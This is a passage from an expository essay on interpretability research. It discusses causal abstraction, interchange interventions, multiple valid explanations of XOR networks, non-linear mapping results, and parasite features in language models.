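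A perfect score also leaves open what a part holds. In the addition example, H might store the first two numbers separately for the network to add later, and swapping H would still give 12. The team checked for this by searching for a second rotation that split a variable into the values it was computed from. In the network that compared pairs, they could not split "the first pair matches" into the identities of the objects. But in a language network that seemed to store whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "car", they could split the variable almost perfectly into the two words. The network was storing the two words, even though the algorithm with a single variable for their relation had passed every swap.

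Researchers soon applied the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested four algorithms as accounts of how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, determines whether a price falls between two limits. All four would give perfect answers, but only those with two true-or-false variables matched the model.

### Counting the explanations that pass

If several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher who finds one may wrongly take it for the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search for every such explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

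Their first search started from circuits. They ran each possible subset of the network on its own, kept the ones that never made a mistake, and listed every way of labelling each one's neurons with logic gates such as "and" and "or" that fitted the neurons' activity. Their second search started from algorithms. They took only two logical formulas for XOR and looked for every mapping from a formula's steps to groups of neurons that achieved perfect interchange accuracy.

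The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

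Many of these circuit readings would probably fail a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them differ only in the function given to the output neuron, which gets signals from two earlier neurons, P and Q. In one reading the output is "not P", and in the other it is "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
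| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings agree on every input and disagree only in the last row, which no input produces but an interchange intervention can. If the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but takes Q from (1, 1), both P and Q are 0. The network should then output 1 on one reading and 0 on the other. The circuit search required no interventions of this kind, so both readings counted as valid.

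The 159 mappings are a more serious problem because they had already passed a test with swaps. But XOR has only four inputs, so there are just 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, compared with a million for the sum of three digits. A harder task might rule out more mappings. Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, although the decline levelled off after about four gates.

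Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Chen and colleagues found many circuits for GPT-2's name task, which also suggests that the problem persists in larger networks.

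They leave open how to respond to this. Researchers could accept several explanations, provided each helps predict and control the network. They could add criteria, although choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. They could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out, or they could combine several kinds of evidence. It may also be impossible to find a unique explanation.

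### When the mapping does the work

Everything so far used groups of neurons or rotations as mappings. But the general definition of causal abstraction permits much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as all strings of text do.
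- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. The mapping translates a layer's activity into a new list of numbers, the researcher swaps some of those numbers, and the mapping translates the result back into activity. After a swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the list is a mixture that no real input produces. Nothing in the network's normal behaviour determines how to translate it back, so an unrestricted mapping can turn it into whatever activity makes the network output 12, and can likewise produce the required output for every other pair. The mapping then works like a table of answers, and the perfect score is little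 evidence of how the network adds.

The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, the algorithm that checks both pairs and the one that checks only the first each scored almost perfectly in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the algorithm that checks both pairs scored above 80% with the most flexible mappings.

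They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a version of the GPT-2 name task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With the most flexible mapping, the algorithm scored 100% even in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. These models do not meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the proof does not cover. Presumably an untrained model can still represent different sentences differently and has some activity that leads to each name, and the mapping can supply the rest.

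Flexible mappings did not always succeed. The score for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%, apparently because the mapping was still too simple. More importantly, the mapping for the name task scored low on names that were not in its training data. That mapping had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule.

### Restricting the mapping

One remedy is to permit only simple mappings, such as rotations. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the name task, the scores for rotations rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive evidence for the restriction but could not give a formal reason for preferring rotations. The restriction could also hide real structure, because some small networks store sequences of symbols in a non-linear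 form.

Simple mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A simple mapping can still make gender appear to control the verb.

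An example with invented numbers shows how. Let g be the activity of the gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let n be the activity that selects the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for each. We can also describe g and n with two new numbers, u = g and v = n − g.

| | u | v | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
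| "Woman" | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | is |
| "Man" with u from "woman" | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | are |

In the last row, v stays at 0 while g changes to +1, so n must become v + g = +1. Swapping the apparent gender has made the verb plural. But the model never uses g, and g and n are connected only by the researcher's choice of coordinates.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They proved that such features exist for linear mappings whenever both directions are present and the inputs are far enough apart. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model, a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation linked gender to the form of the verb.

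The team also tested a more plausible explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. They hypothesized that the model stores whether to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. The team could not make the model do this reliably with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible mapping.

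Further analysis suggested that this was another parasite feature. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, while a direction at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by 10. The same carry signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes little sense if the model uses it for carrying. When the team ablated both directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.

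Here, an ordinary test of necessity cast doubt on a detailed explanation that had passed its swap tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Llama might have a backup mechanism for carrying, as GPT-2 did for its name-mover heads.

### Testing the explanation on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's surprising consequence that a network meeting the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, in their sense of "implement" and with no restriction on mappings. They accept it because each mapping tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that all these algorithms explain its behaviour equally well, since a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do in new situations.

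Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also be able to do this with arrows after learning to tell up from down. A mapping that works like a table of answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. The low score on new names in Pythia is the same kind of failure. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the right restriction on mappings may depend on the system and the task, so they do not propose a single rule.

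This standard has some experimental support. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for predicting whether a language model will answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find its internal variables. One method checks whether the model still represents the key variables of an algorithm, and the other uses the values of those variables to make the prediction. Both did better on such inputs than methods that ignored the variables' causal roles, which suggests that at least some of the variables are more than products of the search. However, predicting that a model will make a mistake is easier than predicting which answer it will give after a swap.

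An average score can also obscure which inputs an explanation works for. Suppose an algorithm fits 80% of the inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both inputs are among them. The interchange accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and a researcher who saw only this score might reject an algorithm that fits most inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests every pair in a sample and sorts the inputs into groups within which swaps succeed. The researcher can then look for what the inputs in a group have in common and limit the claim to inputs of that kind.

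### Accepting several explanations

Some philosophers and researchers doubt that a network must have a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no division of a network into parts is uniquely real, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Scientists often use several models of the same system for different purposes.

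This is persuasive when the explanations answer different questions, as at Marr's three levels. It is less helpful with Méloux and colleagues' networks, because the researchers deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. The output neuron in their XOR circuit might compute "not P" or "Q and not P", but it cannot compute both, because the two give different values when P and Q are 0.

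*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers the opposite view, that a network runs one particular algorithm. Even if it does, researchers need evidence that singles that algorithm out. A preference for simplicity may not be enough, since many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select the smallest accurate ones. In one example, the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity gives no general reason to choose either.

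A more cautious approach is to claim only what all the surviving explanations share. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the evidence as identifying a class of explanations instead of a single true one. In both readings of the XOR circuit, P shows whether the inputs are equal, so a researcher could report this and leave the role of Q open. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers also state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as that a mapping still holds after an intervention. Readers could then see, for example, whether a perfect score depended on allowing only rotations.

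How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on whether any intervention could settle it. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Two explanations of a network could be equivalent in this way, in which case no experiment on the network could distinguish them. But two explanations that correctly predict the results of the same few swaps may still predict different results for others. As in the experiments on mice and flies, a researcher can look for an intervention for which the predictions differ and perform it, and at least one prediction will be wrong.
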